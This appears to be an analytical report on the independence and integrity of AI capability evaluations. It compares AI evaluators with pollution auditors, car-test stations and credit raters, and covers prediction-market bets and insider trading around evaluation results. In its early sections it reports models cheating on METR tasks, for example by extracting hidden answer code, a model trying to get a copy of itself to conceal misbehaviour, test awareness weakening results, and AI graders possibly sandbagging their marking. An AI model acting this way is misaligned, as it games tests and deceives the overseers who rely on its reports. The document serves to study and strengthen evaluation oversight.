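Small scoring errors can prevent an alarm. Suppose a score of 60% triggers the alarm, and the model being tested answers 62% of the questions correctly. If the grader wrongly rejects one in 20 of those correct answers, the reported score will be 58.9%, too low to trigger it. Staff who compared the grader's marks with a human expert's on 50 answers would expect to find only one or two of these mistakes, which would look like ordinary noise.

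Such errors can be unintentional. A grader built from the same model as the one being tested may share its blind spots and fail to recognise a dangerous answer that a specialist would understand. If several evaluators use the same AI grader, they can all repeat its mistake.

Anthropic's policy also addresses deliberate manipulation, warning that AI systems used widely inside AI companies could influence how developers train and deploy their successors, and "the evidence used to assess their safety". For models that can automate large amounts of research, it calls for a careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. This creates a circular problem, because a company may need trustworthy tests to learn whether a model can tamper with tests.

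When a model cheats on a test, the grader's choices can matter more to the result. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take on software tasks that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks, and in one it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon then depended on how METR counted these attempts.

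| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the tests' reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. A grader under pressure could choose the convenient method and defend it on technical grounds. METR published all three estimates and treated none of them as reliable. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. That is a good reason not to rely on a copy of a model as its only grader.

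A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misconduct was very low but not negligible. But it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

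An AI grader might also do worse work, without saying so, if it objected to the purpose of a test. To check for this, an evaluator could have it mark identical answers under different descriptions of the test and compare its marks with a human expert's. If the grader became more lenient or more severe when told that a model's release depended on the score, the evaluator would have a reason to discard its marks.

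## Could bettors or share traders target AI evaluators?

People already bet money on the results of AI evaluations. The most popular contracts are on which company has the best AI model, and Polymarket settles them using LMArena, a public leaderboard whose users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Blockchain News' *Trump officials meet Anthropic as Polymarket puts it at 91%* gives a trading volume of $15.34 million for the best-model market in June 2026, though the winners would have collected much less than that.

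Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?* describes a one-day contract that paid out on whichever model ranked first in LMArena's overall text category at noon Eastern time. The higher unrounded score broke ties in rank, and alphabetical order broke any that remained. That contract attracted only $8,000, but Polymarket Explorer lists $1.88 million for a contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June.

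Other contracts depend on a benchmark score. In one, traders bet on whether any model would reach 90% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025. Polymarket Explorer lists the contract's volume as $191,000 and its main resolution source as the research group Epoch AI.

People also bet play money on METR's time-horizon figure. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* pays out based on the longest time horizon METR measures for any model by the end of the year. Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi appears to offer a real-money version, or a contract on whether a company will declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

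The nearest equivalent is a bet on whether OpenAI will announce that it has created artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 2025 contract drew $358,000, according to Polymarket Explorer. Kalshi has a similar one, and the rules in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* end with "Outcome verified from OpenAI". Such a contract pays out based on what the company announces, regardless of what its model can do.

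People have also bet on a government's safety decision. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to comply with a US government order. Briefs (2026) reported four days later that Kalshi traders gave Fable 5 a 58% chance of returning before July. Meanwhile, according to Blockchain News, Anthropic was presenting its cybersecurity safeguards to officials including the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Traders therefore had money on the outcome of talks that involved government evaluators.

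### Insiders who bet on AI releases

In December 2025 several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information found that four of the accounts had made over $13,000 between them.

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using the company's confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes Wired on an analysis in which Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, flagged 77 positions on OpenAI-related events since March 2023 as suspicious. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts together bet $309,486 on the right outcome. Luck probably doesn't explain these bets, but one person could have opened all 13 accounts, and that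 person may not have worked at OpenAI.

In a larger case, which concerned search trends rather than AI models, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer in May 2026 with using confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). Google said the employee had found the material with a tool open to all its staff. Prosecutors allege that he tried to hide the money trail, and that his account disappeared after other users guessed it belonged to an insider, according to *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

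The people in these cases allegedly learned a result early, and nobody has accused them of changing one. A leak alone does not change the verdict, but an evaluator who has bet on the result has a reason to want a particular answer, and one who has sold a tip can be blackmailed by the buyer.

For *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), Semafor contacted more than 100 companies and other firms in March and found that few had explicit rules on such trading. OpenAI was an exception, having updated its policy before it dismissed the employee. Some companies have since adopted stricter rules. The gunmaker Smith & Wesson, for example, bars staff from any prediction-market position connected to the company, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*. Such a ban is easier to enforce because the employer doesn't have to prove what an employee knew.

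Outside evaluators hold similar secrets. Traders put $369,000 into a contract on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 by 15 June, and METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that month. METR warns its staff that forecasting on public prediction markets is an easy way to let inside knowledge slip. The published wording is advice about leaks, though METR may have a stricter, unpublished rule.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on a result. It also excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. The second rule may not cover a bet on a model's release date, which isn't obviously a financial interest in the company. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, counts prediction-market bets as personal investments, so its conflict-of-interest rules cover them.

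### What changed when Anthropic went public

Since 19 November 2026, people have also been able to bet on Anthropic by trading its shares. The company sold them at $83, and the first public trade was at $111.50, according to InsiderPrint's *Anthropic Goes Public. Now Its Safety Promise Goes on Trial* (2026). In *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), the Associated Press valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day. A 1% fall in that value would erase about $17.5 billion, more than a thousand times the volume of June's best-model market.

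Traders can also take much larger positions in the stock market than in these betting markets. A trader who borrowed and sold $20 million of Anthropic shares, then bought them back after a 5% fall, would make $1 million before costs.

However, the trader would have to guess how investors would react. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could lower the share price by delaying a release, or raise it by showing how capable the model was. Anthropic has not been listed long enough for anyone to know which effect is stronger. Ordinary price swings would also make it hard to measure a reaction or spot a suspicious trade.

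US securities law generally forbids trading on material non-public information when that breaches a duty, such as a duty to an employer. Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would care about it. Skadden's *How to Stay Ahead of the Risk That Your Insiders Could Trade* (2026) explains that event contracts on US-regulated exchanges come under a different law, which classes them as "swaps". In February 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces that law, defined insider trading in these contracts as "misappropriation of confidential information in breach of a pre-existing duty" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *Prediction Markets Have an Insider Trading Problem*, 2026).

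A fact too small to move a share price can still decide a bet. If an evaluator learns that a launch will slip by three days, investors may not care, but the news could be worth thousands of dollars to someone betting on the date. Cleary Gottlieb's *Betting on Company Information* (2026) points out that companies generally wrote their trading policies for securities, so such a bet may fall outside them.

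The CFTC's definition may also fail to cover an independent researcher who bets on a score before publishing it. The information is the researcher's own, so they may not have misappropriated anything. Changing the score to win the bet would be fraud, but someone would have to prove that the change wasn't just a technical choice.

In July 2026 Anthropic was considering requiring all employees who sell shares to do so through plans that fix the sales in advance, according to Reuters, which cited The Information. Such plans stop evaluators from rushing to sell after seeing a bad test result. But evaluators would still benefit from a high share price on the day of the sale, and outsiders could still try to bribe or threaten them.

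### Which verdicts are most exposed?

An attacker can corrupt a public leaderboard without approaching an evaluator, because the votes come from the public. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that roughly a thousand votes could shift an undefended leaderboard in a simulation. The researchers then worked with the operators on defences. An attacker could also try to bribe the operators' staff.

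Small changes in a score can be valuable. Bettors wagered on the score Anthropic's next Mythos model would have when it entered the leaderboard, and "at least 1530" won while "at least 1540" lost. The second contract drew $189,000, according to Polymarket Explorer, and a rise of at most ten points would have reversed its result. AI companies may have more to gain than bettors, since investors use these rankings to judge them. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment were at stake.

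The leaderboard is public, so people might notice a strange jump within hours or days, but that could still be too late for a contract that settles at noon. Manipulation would mostly hurt bettors and the reputations of the models involved, because a popularity ranking shows little about whether a model is dangerous.

A published benchmark score depends on fewer people. An attacker could approach the staff who run or mark the test, or the company that supplies the model. The potential profit is usually small. Orrery's *Will the highest score achieved on Humanity’s Last Exam in 2026* describes a contract on another difficult benchmark with less than $1,000 available to trade against. Other researchers might expose a false score within weeks by repeating the test, if they have access to both the model and the questions.

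A real-money contract on METR's time horizon would be more worrying. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or at least 71, depending on how METR treated cheating. The Manifold question offers 18 possible answers, from "more than 6 hours" to "more than 50 hours". On that model alone, three of them would be true under the lower estimate and all 18 under the higher one. If people could bet heavily on the answer, they would have a reason to bribe whoever decided how to treat cheating. A false figure would also do more harm than a false ranking, because companies and governments use such measurements to judge risk.

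Confidential determinations are the most vulnerable, even though nobody appears to offer a direct bet on them. An attacker can instead bet on a consequence, such as a release date or the share price. The likely targets are the few evaluators, advisers and executives who handle the evidence, some of whom are named in published reports. In the bribery inequality, secrecy makes a false verdict more likely to stand and the attacker less likely to get caught, while share trading increases the possible gain.

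An attacker may need only a delay, not a false verdict. Someone who has bet against a release by 15 June wins if an evaluator asks for another week of testing. The request would look conscientious, and proving otherwise might be impossible. Buying early news of an honest verdict would be even easier, because the evaluator wouldn't have to deceive colleagues. Judging by the known cases of insider betting, leaks are the more likely threat for now.

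### Making the contracts safer

According to the law firm Katten, the CFTC repeated in 2026 guidance that US-regulated exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In the same guidance, the CFTC urged exchanges to consult regulators before listing vulnerable contracts, such as bets on a particular athlete's injury, Unchained reported.

Manatt's *CFTC Defines the Rules of the Road for Prediction Markets* explains that the CFTC worries more about narrow events that somebody can control than about broad outcomes. For example, a bet on how many penalties a referee will give is riskier than a bet on who will win the match. By that reasoning, a contract on one evaluator's finding should be hard to justify, because the evaluator can control the finding just as a referee can control the number of penalties.

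In June 2026 the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed further rules, under which regulators could take 90 days to review a contract and block it if they found it to be against the public interest. The proposal focuses on subjects such as war, terrorism and gaming, so regulators would probably have to use the manipulation standard to stop a bet on an AI evaluation. US rules also have limited force over Polymarket, which operates mainly outside US jurisdiction, although prosecutors have charged people who traded there.

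A stricter rule would ban any contract whose outcome one person can decide. It would rule out bets on a single evaluator's verdict and on whether OpenAI announces AGI. It would also rule out many bets on release dates, since a chief executive can usually postpone a launch.

Kalshi took a milder step in June, when it began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify where they work, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. This makes it harder for evaluators to bet on their own work, but a stranger who plans to bribe them would still pass the check.

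Exchanges could also require agreement among several sources that had each tested the model separately. The FrontierMath contract allowed "a consensus of credible reporting" as an alternative to Epoch AI, but reporters would mostly have repeated Epoch AI's figure. Separate tests cost more and could give different results even if every evaluator was honest, so the contract would need a rule for handling conflicting results.

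Delayed settlement would help most with leaderboards. An exchange could average the ranking over a week, instead of taking it at noon on one day, and then wait for the operators to remove suspicious votes. A delay would help less with a confidential determination, because new evidence might never appear. An open contract also gives bettors time to apply pressure, as the dispute over Emanuel Fabian's missile report showed.

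Exchanges could also be required to get written consent from the source whose findings settle a bet. The Institute for the Study of War had no such say over bets on its map. An evaluator with the right to refuse could reject the contract or insist on a limit on the size of bets, and a limit would reduce the profit from corruption. The evaluator should not accept a fee that rises with trading, because it would then gain from making its verdicts more exciting to bet on.

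### Are the forecasts worth the risk?

The case for these markets is that they can give the public useful information. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), a study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, found that prices were informative and became more accurate as closing approached, though with a systematic bias. A market on capability thresholds could warn governments that a dangerous model was coming. Insider bets might even improve the warning, since a sudden price jump could reveal a finding that a company was withholding.

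Existing AI contracts fall well short of this. Asterisk (2026) counted $25 million in trading on which companies would have the top models, but judged these markets too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. Its author, who built Google's current internal prediction market, still thought better ones could emerge.

The same analysis found that more trading was associated with more accurate prices in markets that lasted at least 90 days, but it found no statistically significant relationship in shorter ones. Large stakes on a daily or weekly AI contract therefore make corruption more profitable without any clear gain in accuracy. For longer questions, real money may improve the forecast, so there is a tradeoff between accuracy and the risk of corruption. Play-money markets such as Manifold offer a compromise, because they can produce a public forecast of METR's results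 without giving anyone winnings that could fund a bribe.

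## Do examiners report differently when the examined party picks and pays them?

Examiners can report very differently once the party they examine no longer chooses and pays them. The best evidence is a two-year randomised experiment on firms that audit factories' pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Studies of car testing and credit ratings have larger samples, but those researchers could only observe existing arrangements, so the leniency they found might have other causes.

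### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996. Each year a highly polluting plant must hire a private auditor, who visits in three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant pays the auditor, but the system has safeguards on paper. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certificate.

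Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. An audit of a typical textile factory should have cost about $800, but plants paid about $480 on average, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly moved about half of them to a different system.

| | Usual system | Changed system |
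|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool of money |
| Fee per audit | About $480 on average | $900; in the second year, $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of readings again, unannounced |

The colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants that had stayed in the usual system. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85%. For soot and other airborne particles, the auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. If plants had been aiming to pollute slightly less than the law allowed, the colleges' readings would also have clustered just under the limit.

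Under the changed system, the gap between reported and re-measured compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the changed one. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms signing up.

Plants in the changed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) about six months after the last audits. The share of readings within the limits rose by only about three percentage points, which could have been chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to close or cut off from electricity. The estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

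The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the changed system got all of them. The changes probably depend on each other. Even with re-checks, an auditor has a reason to be known as lenient if plants can still choose their auditors. Without re-checks, a randomly assigned auditor can take a bribe, and a better-paid one can keep the extra money without doing the work. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay, since the pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began. But nobody randomised the timing, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

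The test also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors they checked. They tentatively estimate that the changes cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though both figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Car tests at a fixed price

Regulating examiners' fees doesn't remove the pressure to be lenient if customers can still choose who examines them. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions for a price set by the state, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on the price of the test, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. Those customers can also bring in later repair work, which is worth far more than the test. For example, servicing and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost an estimated $2,200 a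 year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other test stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Each additional rival station within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher. Because only 7% of cars failed, that increase amounts to stations passing roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

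The researchers did not retest any cars, so they inferred cheating from the pattern of results. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force or university, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. At other stations pass rates did rise, mainly for cars built before 2001. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but this also resets the indicators that show whether the car has checked itself since. The trick worked better on older cars because the rules allowed them two unset indicators, and newer cars only one. Real differences in the cars' condition would not easily explain both patterns.

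New stations, which had few regular customers, responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Individual bribes don't seem to have been the main cause, because inspectors mostly earned hourly wages and undercover operations had found few bribes. Earlier research that Bennett and colleagues cite found that inspectors who changed jobs adopted their new employer's pass rates. So a rule that only banned bribes would miss much of the problem.

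### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. The agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Cheap photocopying had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

The two main rating agencies switched to charging bond issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to compare their ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match, by an average of about 20% of a rating category. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

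Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. It attributes this to issuers sharing more private information with agencies they pay. The fee could both give the agency better information and make it favor the issuer.

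Credit ratings paid for by investors may also be biased. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research suggesting that these ratings favour the positions those investors already hold. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

Researchers disagree about whether competition makes the agencies more lenient. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied US corporate bonds from 1995 to 2006, when Fitch, a smaller agency, was growing much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share was larger, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and S&P's ratings predicted default less well. In one comparison, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years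 as those it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects large profits for decades has more reason to protect its name than one that expects to lose business anyway. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. Those differences may have produced the earlier result, so the evidence that competition corrupts examiners is stronger for car tests than for corporate bonds.

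Neither study covers the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits over the ratings it gave these securities between 2004 and 2007. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the lawsuits alleged that S&P had inflated the ratings and falsely claimed that its business with the investment banks did not influence them. The Washington Times (2015) quoted the attorney general, Eric Holder, as saying S&P admitted that its own executives had complained that the company avoided downgrades for fear of losing business. PBS reported that the settlement did not require S&P to admit wrongdoing.

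In January 2017, Moody's settled with the U.S. Department of Justice and its state partners for nearly $864 million (*Justice Department and State Partners Secure Nearly $864 Million Settlement With Moody's*). According to the department, Moody's acknowledged that it had "used a more lenient standard than it had itself published". In its own announcement, Moody's (2017) stressed that the agreement contained no finding that it had broken the law. Investigators could establish the gap between the two standards because Moody's had published one of them. A similar gap is much harder to prove when an AI company describes its threshold only in general terms.

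A rating agency can reduce the pressure without changing who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of complex debt securities by Griffin and Tang, in which one agency's internal surveillance team judged the risks more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings investors saw. The gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

### Financial auditing after 2002

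After accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act let companies keep paying their own auditors but made the auditors answerable to a new non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates audit firms and can fine them. The Act also made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, instead of the executives whose accounts are being examined.

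The Act also restricts which other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. An audit firm that earns large consulting fees from a client could lose them by criticising the client's accounts, even if its audit fee is safe. An AI evaluator that sold security advice to a developer would have the same problem.

The Act requires the partner who leads an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years, but it lets the company keep the same audit firm. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had argued for making companies change audit firms too, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Changing the partner interrupts a close personal relationship with the client, but the new partner works for the same firm, which still wants to keep that client.

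Gujarat's experience suggests that changing the whole firm may not be enough either. Auditors there had to leave a plant after three years, yet under the usual system they still filed false reports on a large scale. Auditors who must leave one plant need another to hire them, so a reputation for leniency still helps them get work. This is only indirect evidence, because nobody compared auditing in Gujarat with and without the three-year limit.

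Rotation also means losing expertise. Duflo and colleagues point out that a financial auditor has to learn a client's books, and suggest that assignments longer than a year may work better in such complex settings. The loss could be serious in AI testing, where evaluators often have only a few weeks. In the earlier example, a team that tested for four weeks had a 76% chance of finding the technique that reveals a dangerous ability. A new team that spent the first of those weeks learning the company's systems would have only a 66% chance, so rotation would make a false "not crossed" more likely even if everyone was honest.

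### How much of this carries over to AI?

The Gujarat researchers could choose from 42 audit firms in the first year, but very few organisations can test an unreleased AI model for dangerous abilities, and some of those may have to withdraw because of ties to its developer. If only two remain, someone planning a bribe could easily guess which one a random draw will pick. The draw would still stop the developer from choosing the more lenient evaluator or dropping one after an unfavourable report.

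Training more evaluators would make a random draw more useful, but it could also create the kind of competition New York's garages face. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want the number of AI auditors to grow quickly "without compromising quality", and their proposals include standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The car-testing study suggests deciding who chooses the evaluators before many new ones start competing for work.

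The examined party's choice of examiner matters even when no fee changes hands. New York's garages earned the same fixed fee whether a car passed or failed, but they were still more lenient when the driver could easily go elsewhere. METR is in a similar position because it takes no fee but relies on developers for access. Paying evaluators from a central fund, as in Gujarat, would not end this dependence if developers could still turn evaluators away.

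AI evaluators depend more on the examined company's cooperation than pollution auditors do. An auditor can hold a probe in a factory's chimney, while an AI evaluator needs the developer to provide the model and often internal records. A company that disliked its assigned evaluator could provide a limited version of the model or answer questions slowly, and a resulting finding of "not crossed" might look honest. Assigning evaluators at random would work only if companies also had to give them adequate access. The credit-rating evidence points to the same risk, because agencies may have received better information from issuers that paid them.

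The re-checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy. The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor, and got readings that didn't depend on opinion. Part of an AI evaluation can be re-checked in a similar way. A second team could rerun a random sample of automated tests on a saved copy of the model, or mark the same answers again without seeing the first marks. This could catch invented scores, missing results and a grader who had become more lenient. But it couldn't settle whether those scores mean the model would significantly help someone build a weapon, since both teams might share the same wrong assumption.

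Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be risky for the same reason. Auditors in Gujarat earned more for matching a physical measurement, but AI evaluators who earned more for matching another team's judgement would have a reason to predict what that team would say, much like voters who are paid to agree with the majority. A bonus would be safer for tasks with a known answer, such as finding an ability that someone had deliberately trained into a test model.

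Bias is also harder to detect statistically in AI evaluations. The false pollution reports showed up as a cluster just below the legal limit, and the car-test study needed millions of results to detect a bias of less than a tenth of a percentage point. METR's 15 published reports are far too few for this kind of analysis. If three companies each reported a score just under an alarm level, it could easily be a coincidence, so anyone checking for bias would have to examine the evidence behind each verdict.

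The 80% fall in false reports is therefore a poor forecast of what similar changes would achieve in AI. The more general finding, that the same firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed, should carry over. Gujarat already had qualified auditors and severe penalties on paper, but these had not been enough to keep reports honest. The credentials of an AI company's evaluators suggest that they are competent, but don't show that they are free to report what they find.

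In Gujarat, more honest reports reduced pollution mainly at the plants with the most to fear from the regulator. At AI companies, the executives who receive an evaluator's report usually decide how to respond, so even a truthful report from a fully independent evaluator could leave the company's behavior unchanged.

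## What do standards, company policies and laws require of an independent evaluator?

Most of the rules on an AI evaluator's independence come from evaluators and AI companies. The European Union expects outsiders to test the riskiest models, while California and New York let the developer decide whether to use them. Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. Almost none of the existing rules stop a company from choosing its own evaluator, the way the polluting plants in Gujarat did.

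### Standards that evaluators wrote

The main standard is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it on 4 December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the forum. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists staff of Transluce and METR among AEF-1's authors, so evaluators largely wrote the rules for their own work.

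SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, helped to write AEF-1 and has adopted it. According to its published practices, SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the company will release, and for another without safety filters. It chooses its own methods, controls its own write-up and tells readers if its access was too poor to support a conclusion. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, though it sometimes asks a company to cover the costs of an assessment.

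SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some test tasks entirely private. It compares a model's scores on these with its scores on tasks that others have seen. If a developer trained a model to fail the familiar tasks so that it looked harmless, the comparison might reveal a gap between the two sets of scores.

Brundage and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system in January 2026. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims across the whole organisation, including claims about models that only its staff use. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

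At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and his co-authors regard level 1 as the best of current practice and consider METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report an early example. At level 2, the auditor sees more unpublished material, relies less on the company's word and examines risks across the company. They recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

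Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally possible. An auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result only at level 4. For now, even a careful auditor can't rule out that a company held back a bad result or supplied a weakened model.

Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that could win auditing contracts, such as Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know auditing well, but they also have an interest in more of it being done.

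### When companies call in outsiders

Anthropic has the most detailed policy of the three leading companies. The policy requires external review when Anthropic finds that a model has crossed the AI research threshold but leaves important information out of the public Risk Report, so that someone outside the company can examine the omitted information.

Anthropic originally chose these reviewers alone. Version 3.2 of its policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve Anthropic's choice and to request a review itself. It also required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. These changes make it harder for executives to pick a friendly reviewer, but the Trust can only accept or reject the people Anthropic proposes, so it would have to keep refusing if they were all lenient.

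One of METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in the first half of 2026 was broadly favourable, and the other was critical. A reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have endorsed both reports.

In its framework, OpenAI commits to outside testing of safeguards only "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it and if good testers are available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework 25% on third-party replication of evaluations because it contains no explicit commitment to this. The paper also found no commitment to alert anyone when a model reached a Critical threshold. OpenAI did announce that Astra had reached one, which was more than its written policy required.

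Google DeepMind calls in outside experts "as needed", which also lets it decide when to involve them. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' shared industry body, similarly supports outside assessments "where appropriate", to confirm the companies' own findings or add expertise (*FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, 2025). This flexibility can be reasonable, since a minor update may not need a full external test, but it also lets a company skip outside assessment when its internal result is most doubtful.

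### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal requirement. Developers can sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose "systemic risk", meaning very large-scale harm, must appoint qualified independent evaluators to test those models, in addition to doing their own tests.

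The code lets a signatory go without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

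Both exceptions make sense, but the company makes the first judgement about whether either applies. The second is a particular problem while so few organisations can do the work. A company that offered poor access or too little time might be turned down by every good evaluator, and would then be excused from outside testing because its search had failed. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop on what qualifications and independence evaluators should have, so regulators are still working out whom to accept.

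Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to get an outside evaluation before releasing a model. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow SB 53 closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

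CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

The US government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The accord leaves room for legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed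 accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

In early December, the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, so all of them would be looking at once in a field with few candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies did not agree on when the auditors must finish. The accord also calls for the auditor to assess whether a company's controls work, which an auditor could do without deciding whether any model had crossed a capability threshold.

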